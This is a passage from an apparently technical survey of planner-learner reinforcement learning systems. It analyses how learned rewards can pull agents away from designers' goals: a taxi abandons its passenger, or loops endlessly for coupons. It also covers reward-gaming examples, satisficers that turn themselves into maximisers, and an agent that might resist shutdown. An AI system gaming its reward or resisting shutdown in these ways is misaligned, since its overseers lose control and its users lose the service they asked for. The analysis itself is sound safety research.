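The program detects a violation only after the agent has hit the plant, although Yao and colleagues describe the constraints as "strictly enforced". The system also predicts rewards from past experience and scales them to a tenth of their original size, which may discourage a bad move but cannot block it. The printed algorithm doesn't pass the forbidden list to the planner, so the planner may propose an action that breaks the rule.

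As written, the algorithm also ends the episode before the line that updates the policy, so the agent would never learn from the penalty. Violations declined in the experiments, so the actual program presumably did the update first.

### How well did the agent obey?

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Yao and colleagues added a blue stone to the room and gave the instruction "Do not touch the stone." Violations became more frequent over the first 700,000 samples and then quickly declined. By 1.5 million samples, they had stopped, and the agent could still complete the task. In its own test, SORL had learned the entire room within the first 700,000 samples.

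In Office World, Yao and colleagues used two versions of the grid, one with plants to avoid and another with plants and a printer. They counted violations in the second version for three agents:

- one that learned the two single deliveries before the combined task
- one that started directly with the combined task
- one that had already trained in the version without the printer

The total levelled off in all three cases. The agent that learned the simpler tasks first broke the rules far less often than the one that started with the combined task.

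The agents therefore learned to follow the rules only by first breaking them. That is acceptable when the rules concern a stone in a video game, but a hospital robot that must not bump into patients would need to follow them from its first day or learn in a simulator.

Yao and colleagues did not compare these results with SORL plus a hand-written penalty for touching the stone. Such a penalty might have worked just as well. The language model is convenient because it lets a user state the rule in a sentence, but the tests do not show that using the model improves compliance.

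Ending the episode is a stronger deterrent than deducting points, because the agent cannot break the rule and go on to collect a large reward. But it can backfire when the agent loses points at every step. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and is 17 steps from a delivery worth 5 points. Finishing the job would mean a net loss of 12 points. If bumping into a plant ends the episode with a penalty of 10, the agent does better by hitting the plant. Moves in *Montezuma's Revenge* carry no penalty, so the tests there could not reveal this problem.

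The method also limits what a user can say. It reduces an instruction to a list of things to avoid, so "stay away from the printer while you are carrying coffee" would lose its condition. It cannot easily express a duty either. "Always deliver the passenger" would have to become a ban on "passenger not delivered", which is true from the start and would end every episode on the first move. LLM-SOARL can restrict how the agent earns its reward, but the agent would still leave the passenger behind in the taxi's eighth task.

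### Learning the model without giving up the goal

SORL both learned the action model and let the score replace the designer's goal. Other recent systems learn the action model without replacing the goal.

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model, but to propose skills along with their preconditions and effects. Reinforcement learning trains the skills, and the language model then corrects its proposals using successful attempts. For example, it might increase the amount of iron listed as necessary for an iron pickaxe. The goal is set from outside, and the loop continues until the agent achieves it. In Craftax-Classic, a crafting game, the agent collected a diamond in 88.2% of attempts, 1.9 times the rate of the best competing method. In the full version of the game, it reached the Gnomish Mines 9.1% of the time, while the other methods never reached them.

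*Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) describes a navigation system whose planner starts with an incomplete map. When the learner fails to get from one place to the next, the program marks that step as impossible and plans again. The destination stays the same throughout. Every action is penalized until the agent arrives, and no action earns a positive reward, so this formulation cannot include a side reward that would draw the agent away from its destination.

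In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026), Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues give their agent a list of goals, ordered from easy to hard. The agent learns a skill for each goal and a model of what the skills do. A language model may suggest an intermediate goal, but only one that the agent can already achieve. They tested the agent on three Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, and on a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. The agent mastered more skills with less data than the methods they compared it with.

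*SLAP* (2025) describes a planner that learns shortcuts during training and adds them to its options. These shortcuts change its plans, and it drops any that fail, but each new task still comes with its own goal.

None of these systems was tested on anything like the ten taxi tasks, in which the reward gradually diverged from the designer's goal. But their results show that an agent can correct or build its own model of the world while someone else sets its goal.

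### Who fixes what

The designers write the reward in all four of the systems below. They differ in who determines the rest.

| System | Action model | Goal | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEORL | The designer writes it, and the learner adds gain values. | The designer fixes the final state, and the loop updates the quality bound. | The designer writes them into the action model, and the planner cannot break them. |
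| SDRL | The designer writes it, and the learner adds gain values. | The loop sets the quality bound, with no required final state. | The designer writes them into the action model, but they do not cover the moves within an option. |
| SORL | The system learns it, using the designer's propositions and symbol grounding. | The loop sets a score to beat. | There are none apart from penalties in the reward. |
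| LLM-SOARL | The system learns it, as in SORL. | The loop sets a score to beat. | The user states them in ordinary language, and the program penalises violations after they happen. |

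## When does plan revision stop?

In PEORL and SDRL, plan revision ends when the planner finds no plan that scores higher than the last one, so the rewards and the action model determine whether the search ends and how long it takes.

### A fixed target and a rising one

PEORL's notation would also let a designer write "quality ≥ 10" and leave it at that. Take the two delivery routes from the earlier example, a direct route worth 12 points and a detour worth 18. The published loop returns a plan only when the solver finds nothing, so with a fixed target of 10 it would drive the direct route forever. It needs one more test:

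```
repeat:
    plan ← solver(..., quality ≥ n, ...)
    if the solver finds no plan:
        report that no plan reaches n, and stop
    run the plan and update its gain values
    if the plan's score is still at least n:
        return plan
```

The second test matters because untried actions have a very high default value, so any new route appears to meet the target until the taxi has driven it.

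| Quality condition | Routes driven | Result |
|---|---|---|
| at least 10 | direct | direct route, 12 points |
| at least 15 | direct, then detour | detour, 18 points |
| at least 20 | direct, then detour | no plan reaches the target |
| more than the last score | direct, then detour | detour, 18 points |

Suppose the city opens a third route, longer than the others but worth 25 points. With a target of 15, the search still ends at the detour, but the rising bound makes the taxi move on to the new route.

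In every row, the solver looks for a plan that meets a given condition. Raising the condition after every success turns this search for a good-enough plan into a search for the best one. The charge of unbounded optimization is correct about the goal, because no score counts as enough, but the search can still end. If the best possible taxi trip earns 18 points, no plan can score higher, so the search has to stop there.

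### The termination theorem

Lyu and colleagues prove a theorem about when SDRL stops. If R-learning converges, the loop ends if and only if an optimal plan exists. The proof depends on positive cycles, which are sequences of actions that return to their starting state with a net gain in reward. It runs as follows:

1. Once the values have settled, an option's gain value equals its reward plus the change in Φ, the highest R value in a state.
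2. The loop continues as long as some plan beats the last one, so it ends only if plan quality has an upper limit.
3. Quality has an upper limit only if no plan contains a cycle whose gain values add up to more than zero. Otherwise the planner could repeat the cycle and raise the score each time.
4. A cycle ends in the state where it began, so the changes in Φ cancel and its gain values add up to its total reward.
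5. The loop therefore ends exactly when no plan contains a positive cycle, which is also when a best plan exists.

The paper does not explain why a best plan must exist if there are no positive cycles, but the argument is short. If a plan visits a symbolic state twice, cutting out everything between the two visits leaves a valid plan that ends in the same state. Its score is at least as high because the removed part gained nothing. Repeating the cut eventually leaves a plan that visits no state twice. A model with finitely many states has only finitely many such plans, so one of them has the highest score of any plan.

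Unlike SDRL's optimality theorem, this theorem does not require every plan to end in a state with no further options, because the Φ terms cancel wherever the plan ends.

Plan revision still stops only once the learned values have settled. Suppose the taxi drove from square B to square A early on and recorded a value of −1. Later it learned that B is a good place, so it recorded a value of 5 for the move from A to B. The two values add up to 4, although the round trip loses 2 points. Until further practice corrects the values, the planner can raise a plan's score by adding round trips between A and B.

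### A coupon that comes back

The coupon in SDRL's taxi experiment gives its reward only once. Suppose instead that it reappears whenever the taxi returns for it. The coupon is worth 10 points and a lap to collect it takes 4 moves, so each lap gains 6 points. A direct delivery takes 8 moves and earns 12 points.

| Laps before delivery | Moves | Plan quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 |
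| 2 | 16 | 24 |
| 8 | 40 | 60 |
| 18 | 80 | 120 |

If the solver tries shorter plans first, each pass adds one lap once the values have settled. With a limit of 40 moves per plan, the search ends with eight laps and a quality of 60, after the taxi has made nine trips and 216 moves in total. Without a limit, no plan is best, because another lap improves any plan. On the 50th trip, the taxi would make 204 moves to complete a delivery that needs 8.

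PEORL's fixed destination does not prevent this, because every plan in the table ends with a delivery and so meets PEORL's goal. The goal rules out plans that abandon the passenger, but it allows plans that deliver the passenger very late. Yang and colleagues prove no termination theorem for PEORL, but the same argument applies to any positive cycle from which the taxi can still reach its destination.

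The problem arises because the planner adds up rewards. Every plan in the table earns exactly 1.5 points per move, so a planner that compared average reward per move would have no reason to add laps. Schwartz designed R-learning for this measure. But comparing averages would not always solve the problem. If the coupon were worth 12 points, each lap would earn 2 points per move, and extra laps would bring the plan's average closer to 2. There would still be no best plan, but the improvements would shrink towards zero.

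A coupon that gives a reward only once breaks the cycle if the action model has a fluent for whether the coupon has been collected. After collecting it, the taxi can return to the same square but not to the same symbolic state, and another lap loses 4 points.

If the designer forgets the fluent, the planner will count 10 points for every visit. Suppose it plans eight laps. The taxi earns 9 points on first entering the coupon's square (10 less 1 for the move) and loses 1 point on each of the next seven entries. If each new result has a weight of one half, and we ignore the other terms in the update, the recorded value ends up close to −1. The planner then skips the coupon on the next trip, even though it is available again.

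### Every permitted action gets a trial

The high default for untried actions also delays the end of the search, because one untried action puts a valid plan over any quality bound. The loop can therefore end only after the agent has tried every action in every state where a valid plan uses it.

The standard taxi map has 34 pairs of neighbouring squares with no wall between them, so there are 68 possible moves. The taxi can make each move with or without the passenger, which gives 136 moves to try, plus one correct pick-up and one correct put-down. A short trip uses about ten of these 138 actions. This fits PEORL's first taxi experiment, where the taxi tried longer and longer plans before returning to the shortest.

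In the taxi task, each extra trial lost a few points, but in Grid World each could lose many more. An agent can enter a square with a bumper from up to four sides. The symbolic state also records whether the door is inactive, active or open, and each combination of side and door state counts as a separate action to try. If followed literally, the algorithm may make the agent hit the same bumper 12 times, losing up to 30 points each time. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of these actions the agent had tried by the end of the experiment.

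A designer should therefore expect the agent to do, at least once, everything the action model allows. Learned values can discourage the agent from repeating an action but cannot stop it from trying the action initially. If an action must never happen, the designer has to forbid it in the model or choose a default value low enough to keep it out of every plan.

### What ends the search in practice

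Even without positive cycles, a solver can have trouble proving that no better plan exists. If it looks for plans of one step, then two, then three, there is always a longer plan to try, so somebody has to set a maximum length.

If no cycle gains reward, some best plan visits no symbolic state twice, so the number of symbolic states is a safe limit on plan length. A taxi trip with a given passenger and destination has 51 symbolic states: 25 squares with the passenger waiting, 25 with the passenger aboard, and the delivery. A plan that visits each state at most once has at most 50 actions, so once the values have settled, a limit of 50 actions cannot exclude the best score, though a lower limit might.

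With a positive cycle, the move limit determines the result. In the coupon example, raising the limit from 40 moves to 80 doubles both the final score, from 60 to 120, and the length of the trip. A programmer who chose 80 just to be safe would unintentionally set the length of the passenger's trip.

A time-out, such as TMP-RL's limit of five seconds per solver call, has a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues call this an "anytime" property because the program has a usable plan whenever the search stops. In the returning-coupon example, a faster computer might fit more laps into the five seconds, so new hardware could change the taxi's behaviour.

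That could not happen in their simulated office. The robot's reward was the negative of the time it took, so every cycle lowered its total reward. The same is true of the earlier mail robot, which only added up costs. A designer can rule out positive cycles by giving positive rewards only to actions that end the task.

The search can also end after a set number of episodes. Lyu and colleagues' published loop for SDRL has a last episode, while PEORL's has none. Stopping at a set episode does not guarantee a good plan, because each plan only has to beat the one before it and scores can fall with practice. To keep the best plan, the program would have to store it separately.

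None of the published algorithms checks for positive cycles, although the standard Bellman–Ford algorithm can find them. Bellman–Ford detects loops whose total weight is negative, so reversing the signs of the rewards makes it detect loops that gain reward. On Grid World's 1,200 symbolic states and roughly 4,560 moves, it needs about 5.5 million simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in under a second. A program could run this check on the learned values before each planning pass and alert the designer to any positive cycle.

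### Settling for enough

Length limits and time-outs stop the search without defining a satisfactory result. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon studied an alternative he called satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on safety methods, describes a satisficer as an agent that picks the first action above some threshold. The hope is that the agent will find the behaviour the designer wanted before it finds a way to exploit a faulty reward.

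PEORL with a fixed target would be a satisficer of this kind. With the returning coupon, a target of 10 is enough for the taxi to deliver its passenger in 8 moves. The target has to be chosen sensibly, though, because a target of 50 would require seven laps before the delivery.

A target also doesn't specify how the points must be earned. In the ten-task taxi experiment, a version of SDRL with a target of 5 could have accepted a plan that only collected the coupon as early as the first task, since the coupon alone earned about 6 points. Only a required final state would have ruled out plans that ignored the passenger.

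Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raised a more general objection. For any goal, a maximiser can expect to do at least as well as a satisficer. The easiest way for a satisficer that can rewrite its own program to reach its target may therefore be to turn itself into a maximiser. Commenters on the post added that it could also build a maximising helper, which might continue after the satisficer had reached its target.

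One commenter gave an example from a game show. A contestant who needs an expected prize of 9 paperclips tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or wait and get 10. A satisficer takes the 9, so before the toss her expected prize is only 8.5, below her target. If she turns herself into a maximiser, she will wait for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

These objections hardly apply to the taxi. Its action model contains only moves, a pick-up and a put-down, so no valid plan can rewrite the program or build a helper. The planner also avoids the game-show problem because it scores a whole plan before the taxi starts, instead of accepting each step separately.

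Another comment on Armstrong's post applies even to the smallest planner. A target does not determine what the agent does when several options meet it. With a target of 10 and a limit of 40 moves, the taxi could meet the target by delivering the passenger directly or after eight laps. It delivers directly only because the solver looks for short plans first. A solver that searched in another order might choose the plan with eight laps. The designer could prevent this by asking for the shortest plan that meets the target.

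An agent with a modest target can also take extreme actions if they make success more certain. For example, an agent that needs to make only ten paperclips might stop people from switching it off before it finishes. In a small planner, the designer can read the list of actions and remove anything drastic. But that list does not include the moves inside an option, so the agent could still meet its target by pushing a door hard enough to break it.

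The risk is greater for SORL, which adds a new action to its model whenever something new happens. A target limits how many points the agent seeks, but the number of actions it can use to get them keeps growing. Armstrong's objection would become serious if those actions included changing the agent's own program or starting another one.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in 2015. Her quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a person's. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it tends toward always choosing the best action in that distribution.

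Suppose a taxi firm has records of 100 trips by human drivers in the town with the returning coupon. The driver went straight to the destination in 90 trips, did one lap first in 9, and did eight laps first in 1. A 0.1-quantilizer copies one of the ten highest-scoring trips at random.

| Driver | Chance of no laps | Chance of one lap | Chance of eight laps | Average extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
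| human drivers | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.68 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 90% | 10% | 6.8 |
| maximiser | 0% | 0% | 100% | 32 |

At worst, the quantilizer's passengers lose ten times as much time as the human drivers' passengers. The quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't have to know the cost, which makes the guarantee useful when the reward leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, adds that no other strategy with this limit on cost has a higher expected reward.

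The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If human drivers often cause accidents, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause ten times as many. An action model cannot supply the distribution by itself, because it specifies which plans are possible but not which are normal. Treating all valid plans as equally likely would work badly, because the number of possible routes multiplies with every extra move and almost all of the plans would be long, aimless drives.

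MIRI also reports that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. In the taxi example, human drivers do eight laps on two particular trips in a row one time in 10,000. A quantilizer that chooses each trip separately does so one time in 100, which is 100 times as often. If the harm from each trip adds up, the total stays within the tenfold limit, but harm from a combination of trips may exceed it. For the same reason, a planner should quantilize whole plans rather than each action separately.

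Experiments have given mixed results. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared quantilizers with imitators and reward-maximising learners on three tasks with faulty rewards:

- In *Mountain Car*, the reward was the car's displacement to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish.
- In *Hopper*, the reward was how far a simulated walker leaned forward. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
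- In *Video Pinball*, the reward was the game score. The maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks by the designer's standard. They clearly beat imitation only in *Hopper*, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey also proves that the useful guarantee holds only if the reward cannot underrate an action by more than a fixed amount. Only *Video Pinball* met this condition, so the theory did not predict the method's success in *Hopper*.

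### What the limits cost

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that satisficers and quantilizers may not be worth using, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where maximising would do no harm. The objection is strong for a general-purpose system, whose users want good solutions to hard problems. The owner of the two-route taxi, however, can calculate that a target of 10 gives up 6 points per trip, and decide whether the shorter search is worth that loss.

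The same paper discusses training agents not to look far ahead and warns that a simple version of this could make them incapable of long-term planning. A tight limit on plan length prevents laps for coupons but has the same drawback. SDRL needed a plan of seven options to open the door in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which a limit of six would have ruled out.

In a discussion of risk-averse AI on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, one of the people who proposed the approach calls training a quantilizer an open problem. The risk-averse approach gives an AI diminishing returns from each extra unit of what it wants, so that it prefers a safe, moderate gain to a gamble on a huge one. Unlike quantilizing, this is still a form of maximising. It would not stop the taxi from adding laps, because a certain gain of 6 points is still a gain, however little the taxi values it.

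Training is much less of an obstacle for a small planner. If a program can list the valid plans and has records of how people drive, it can rank the plans and draw one at random. It would have to leave out the high default for untried actions, or untested plans would fill the top of the ranking. No such list exists for a neural network that chooses among a vast number of moves. Carey's quantilizers had to learn by imitating the best demonstrations, and they only approximated the theoretical distribution.

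### How much can a maximiser lose?

In a small domain, plain maximising may be safe enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a simple result about a finite set of options. Let S(p) be the score the system gives to plan p and H(p) its true value to people. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, whichever plan one picks. If the system chooses plan a and the truly best plan is b, then

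H(a) ≥ S(a) − ε ≥ S(b) − ε ≥ H(b) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the system chose a for having the highest score. If the reward is off by at most 2 points for any route, a taxi that picks the route with the highest reward loses at most 4 points compared with the best choice.

The condition must hold for every plan the system could choose, including plans nobody has tested. A designer with ten valid plans can check them all, but positive cycles make this much harder. Suppose the owner cares only about deliveries, not coupons. A trip with k laps then scores 12 + 6k but has a true value of 12 − 4k, so the error is 10k. With at most one lap, the error is no more than 10 points, and the taxi's choice loses the owner 4 points. With up to eight laps, the error can reach 80 points, and the loss is 32. If there is no limit on plan length, no fixed ε covers every plan, and the guarantee no longer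 applies.

According to the paper, the result does not establish safety if the evaluation leaves out a critical constraint. A list of ten plans helps establish safety only if someone can judge how each plan affects the passenger, the other traffic and the door. If a system learns new actions as it goes, someone would have to keep judging new plans for as long as the list grows.

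## What can an observer predict?

An observer may want to predict four things about a planner-learner system: which actions it will never take, where its plan will end, which plan it will choose next, and how it will move while an option runs. Each prediction requires different information, and learned values make some much harder than others.

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish predictability from other properties of plans. They call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects, and legible if it shows which of several possible goals the agent is pursuing. Any one of the taxi's six shortest routes is explicable, even if the observer can't predict which one the taxi will take. A taxi that always drives through the same empty corner is predictable, but puzzling to anyone who doesn't know about the bonus there.

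*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) expresses predictability as a probability. After seeing the first part of the behaviour, the observer assigns a probability to each way it could continue. If the six routes are equally likely, the one that starts with two moves east has a probability of 1/6 before any move, 1/3 after the first move and 1 after the second.

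### Which actions will never happen

An observer needs only the action model to list the actions that PEORL, TMP-RL or SDRL will never attempt. The taxi task, for example, has 3,000 combinations of state and action. Suppose the model permits a move only where there is no wall, a pick-up only on the passenger's square, and a put-down only at the destination with the passenger aboard. It then permits 1,360 moves, 16 pick-ups and 4 put-downs, and rules out the other 1,620 combinations.

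Learned values take nothing away from this prediction, since they cannot make an invalid plan valid.

An observer with a complete copy of SORL's learned model still cannot rule out any low-level move. An action missing from the model may be one the agent has not yet come across, and Zhuo and colleagues make the option for random moves available in every state.

### Where the plan will end

In PEORL and TMP-RL, the observer also needs to know the designer's goal. If the program finds a plan and every option succeeds, the passenger will be at the destination, whatever the agent has learned about rewards.

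The goal usually fixes only part of the final state. PEORL's taxi can finish a delivery with or without having visited the bonus square, and the learned values determine which. Each yes-or-no fluent the goal leaves out can double the number of acceptable final states, so ten could allow up to 1,024. Suppose an office robot has to bring a parcel to a room, and closing a door behind it takes ten seconds. If its reward is the negative of the time it takes, the robot will learn to leave the doors open, so an owner who wants them shut has to include that in the goal.

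SDRL has no required final state, so an observer can't predict it just by watching the taxi and needs to know the rewards and the current gain values. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an observer can predict an agent correctly while being wrong about its goal, because the agent may do what the observer expects while pursuing something else. An observer who watched SDRL's taxi deliver passengers for most of the first 14,000 episodes could easily have concluded that delivery was its goal, but the taxi stopped delivering them in the eighth task.

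An observer who knows the rewards can in principle predict SDRL's final state, but only if their information is up to date. With PEORL, an observer who has read the goal once can rely on it until somebody rewrites it.

### Which plan comes next

Value feedback harms predictability the most. A plain planner returns a shortest plan, so an observer who knows the model and the goal has a short list of candidates. The example with six shortest routes, each four moves long, also has 120 routes of six moves, counting those that double back. An observer who knows that a bonus might justify two extra moves, but not where the bonus is, has 126 candidates instead of six. Walls and the edge of the map would reduce this number.

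The observer can shorten the list again with more information:

- the current gain values, including which actions the agent has not tried
- the quality bound
- the order in which the solver searches
- any limit on plan length or computing time

In the earlier two-route example, an observer would need to know the search order to predict the first trip, and the gain values and the bound to predict the second. The published algorithms do not specify which plan the solver returns if several plans of the same length qualify.

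The most reliable way to predict the next plan is to run a copy of the planner with the same facts and settings, and on a computer of the same speed if the solver has a time limit. This predicts only one plan ahead, because the plan after that depends on a reward that the agent will learn only by running the next plan. An observer who knows all the rewards can simulate the whole sequence in the taxi task, where actions always succeed, but not in an office where people take a random time to open doors.

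A person without such a copy would struggle. Chakraborti and colleagues note that almost all the work they survey assumes a perfectly rational observer, whereas real people may be able to think only a few steps ahead. Showing the person every gain value would help little, because they would still have to add the values along many possible plans. A list of the highest-scoring plans would be more useful.

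Once the values have settled, the agent repeats its last plan, so its behaviour is easy to predict. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people need less explicable behaviour as they get used to an agent's quirks, although the studies they review cover only single encounters. A regular passenger could get used to the taxi's detour without knowing the reason for it, but that familiarity would no longer help them predict the route once the rewards changed and the agent revised its plan.

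### Measuring how much a plan has changed

An observer who expects the old plan will be slightly wrong after some revisions and completely wrong after others. Planning researchers call the similarity between an old plan and its replacement plan stability. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued that stability is valuable when the world or the goal has changed and the old plan no longer works. In their experiments, adapting the old plan preserved more of it than planning from scratch and was more efficient.

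Their measure, as Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, describe it, looks at the actions that are missing from the new plan and the extra ones it contains. Adding the two gives a distance between the plans. Here is PEORL's taxi before and after it learns about the bonus, written in larger steps than its single moves:

- **Before:** drive to the passenger, pick up, drive to the destination, put down.
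- **After:** drive to the passenger, pick up, drive to the bonus square, drive to the destination, put down.

Nothing is missing and one action is extra, so the distance is 1. The table compares this revision with three others. The second is what SDRL's taxi did in its eighth task, if its earlier plan had five steps of this size: drive to the coupon, drive to the passenger, pick up, drive to the destination, and put down.

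| Revision | Missing actions | Extra actions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi adds a detour to the bonus square. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The taxi collects the coupon and leaves out the delivery. | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The taxi drives to the destination but does not let the passenger out. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The mail robot visits its three people in reverse order. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance is larger for the abandoned delivery than for the detour, as one would hope. But it is no larger for keeping a passenger locked in the taxi than for the detour. It is zero for the mail robot's reversed route, because the measure doesn't depend on order.

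Patrón and Birch take order into account. They find the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order, count the actions outside it, and divide by the total number of actions in the two plans. For the mail robot, the longest common sequence is a single visit. Two visits are missing and two are extra, so the difference is 4/6, or about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also compare the final states that the two plans should produce, but this comparison can miss how much a change matters. Suppose the taxi's model has just two relevant facts, "bonus collected" and "passenger delivered". Adding the detour changes one fact, and so does abandoning the delivery. Both changes count as equally large unless the designer gives the delivery more weight. PEORL's fixed goal already does this by making the delivery compulsory.

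The published planner-learner loops do nothing to keep this distance small. They plan from scratch on every pass, and the quality bound applies only to scores. A designer could have the program calculate the distance after each revision and ask an operator to approve large changes. The solver could also search for the plan closest to the old one among those that beat the bound, though this might delay finding a very different and much better plan.

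### What happens inside an option

An observer needs an option's policy to predict the agent's moves during that option. In Grid World, the plan specifies only "push", but the learner keeps a table with a value for each of the 61 possible forces, so an observer can look up which force currently has the highest value.

An observer with a copy of SDRL's neural networks could predict an option's moves by running the copy on the same images, but could hardly predict them by inspecting the weights. Without a copy, the observer knows only where the option starts, where it should end and the maximum number of moves it may take.

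The agent's behavior after a failed option is less clear. In SDRL's printed algorithm, the program goes on to the next step when an option runs out of moves, even if the option has not reached its end state. Elsewhere in the paper, Lyu and colleagues write that an option starts only if its starting conditions hold. They do not specify what happens when these conditions fail, for example because the character missed a ladder, so even an observer with the plan and all the networks could not predict from the paper what the agent does next.

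Value feedback contributes to this uncertainty only indirectly, by determining which options the agent practises. The controllers do not learn from the gain values, so a system with the same networks and a permanently fixed plan would be just as hard to predict at this level. Klissarov and colleagues compare such hierarchies to layers of software, which can make the overall structure clearer while hiding important details.

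### Effects that the model leaves out

An action model describes only the changes its author included, which limits what an observer can foresee. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any change a plan makes that its goal does not specify. They note that people usually write planning models by hand for one task, often without the symbols needed to describe side effects.

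The main example is a robot truck that has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and a beaver and a raccoon can no longer cross those squares. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it cuts the animals off from all three places they might want to reach. The truck can also clean as many as three squares, and a plan that includes cleaning leaves only one place out of reach.

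A planner can find the cleaner plan because the model has fluents for oil. Without them, cleaning a square would add a step but change nothing in the model, and an observer who read the direct plan would have no warning about the oil.

A more general precaution has the same weakness. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) measures a plan's disruption by counting how many propositions differ between the initial and final states. If no proposition mentions oil, the leak adds nothing to the count.

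Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, write that a person specifying a goal cannot directly forbid a side effect that the model has no vocabulary for, even if they foresee it. If the model has the vocabulary but wrongly treats the effect as impossible, forbidding it does not help much, because a plan that avoids the effect in the model may still cause it in the real world.

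Learned values can fill part of this gap, as when PEORL learned to avoid Grid World's unmodelled bumpers. This works only if the harm lowers the reward. The truck loses no points when the beaver cannot reach its tree, so practice would not teach it to clean up. Even when learning works, someone who reads only the action model will not know why the agent avoids certain squares.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect people to leave more out of the goals they set for planners with learned models, because they won't know everything the model contains. But they also expect that a learned model may have a much larger vocabulary than a handwritten one, which would let a planner detect side effects that nobody had thought of. SORL doesn't offer this benefit, because people still write its list of propositions. If the list doesn't mention a vase, the agent can break the vase while making random moves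 and the model won't represent the damage. The planner will never aim to break a vase, but a learned option may still knock one over while doing something else.

As one remedy, Klassen and colleagues discuss offering the user several different plans to choose from. A user who knows that the truck leaks can reject the direct route even though the model doesn't include oil. This is a good use of readable plans, but it takes human effort. In PEORL's first taxi experiment, the taxi took about 1,000 episodes to return to the shortest plans, so a user who had to approve every revision might face hundreds of decisions.

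### When the symbols are wrong

A plan's wording is only as reliable as its symbol grounding. Suppose the character in SDRL's game jumps past the key without picking it up, but the boxes drawn around the two overlap. The grounding function counts the character as having the key, so the option ends and the controller receives its reward. A log of the plan would record that the agent fetched the key and carried it to the door, although it never had the key.

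Training could make such errors more common. The controller learns to do whatever makes the function return success, and touching the box may be easier than taking the key.

In this case the missing 100 points would reveal the mistake. But only two of the seven options in SDRL's final plan earn points from the game, so if the function wrongly reported that the character had reached a ladder, the score would look normal at that moment.

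Small error rates add up because the program checks for the end of an option after every move. If each check had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting success, and the errors were independent, a 200-move plan would have about an 18% chance of at least one false report (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Successive images look similar, so real errors would probably come in clusters. Lyu and colleagues give no error rate.

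In SORL, a recognition error can also enter the action model. Suppose the program fails to detect the key in one image while the character is standing at the right ladder. It records a change from "key exists" to "key gone" and creates an action that is supposed to make the key disappear when the character is at that ladder. The agent cannot repeat this reliably, so the action's success rate stays low and its exploration bonus stays high. Because SORL explores its actions in order, a single action of this kind could delay all the later ones. This possibility follows from the rules Zhuo and colleagues give, but they do not discuss it.

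### Are these systems interpretable?

Lyu and colleagues describe SDRL as "interpretable by construction" because its options correspond to symbolic actions that people can read. They call interpretability a qualitative metric and offer success curves as evidence, but an observer can use these curves to explain the agent's choices only afterwards. An observer could not have predicted from the plan or the action model that the agent was about to lose the skill of reaching the left of the skull.

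Zhuo and colleagues present tables of the actions that SORL has learned. A reader can work out from the Office World table, but not from the weights of a neural network, that the agent must have coffee before it can deliver any and that a delivery earns 100 points.

However, the program names its actions only by number, and the tables for *Montezuma's Revenge* define action 1 differently. It takes the character from the middle ladder to the right door in the first table and to the right ladder in the second. This is probably a slip, but a reader who used the wrong table would predict the wrong destination.

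Neither paper reports an experiment in which people tried to predict what the agent would do. The curves and tables support the claim that a person can read the current plan and find out which skills the agent has, but not that the person can foresee the next plan. For example, every plan for SDRL's taxi was readable, but readability alone would not have let a person foresee the plan that left the passenger behind.

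A direct test with the taxi would be simple. One group of people would see the action model and the last plan, and a second group would also see the gain values and the quality bound. Both groups would predict the final state and the next plan, and the experimenters could score the predicted plans with Patrón and Birch's measure. The instructions would need care, because Chakraborti and colleagues warn that people in such experiments may describe what they would like an agent to do instead of what they expect. The test would also have to include a change in reward like the one before the taxi's eighth task. Otherwise, people could score well by predicting that the taxi would repeat its last plan.

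## Which designs keep the goal and limits fixed?

PEORL and SDRL use learned values to choose the next plan, while other systems limit what those values can affect. In some, the learner can choose only among plans that a planner has accepted. In others, the values estimate only how likely a skill is to work. Researchers designed most of these systems to learn faster rather than more safely, but the results show how much a system can learn without being able to change its goal.

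### Choosing among accepted plans

DARLING, short for Domain Approximation for Reinforcement Learning, never sends learned values to its planner. Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016), in *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, describe three steps:

1. The planner generates every plan that reaches the goal within a length limit. In all the experiments, the limit was 1.5 times the length of the shortest plan.
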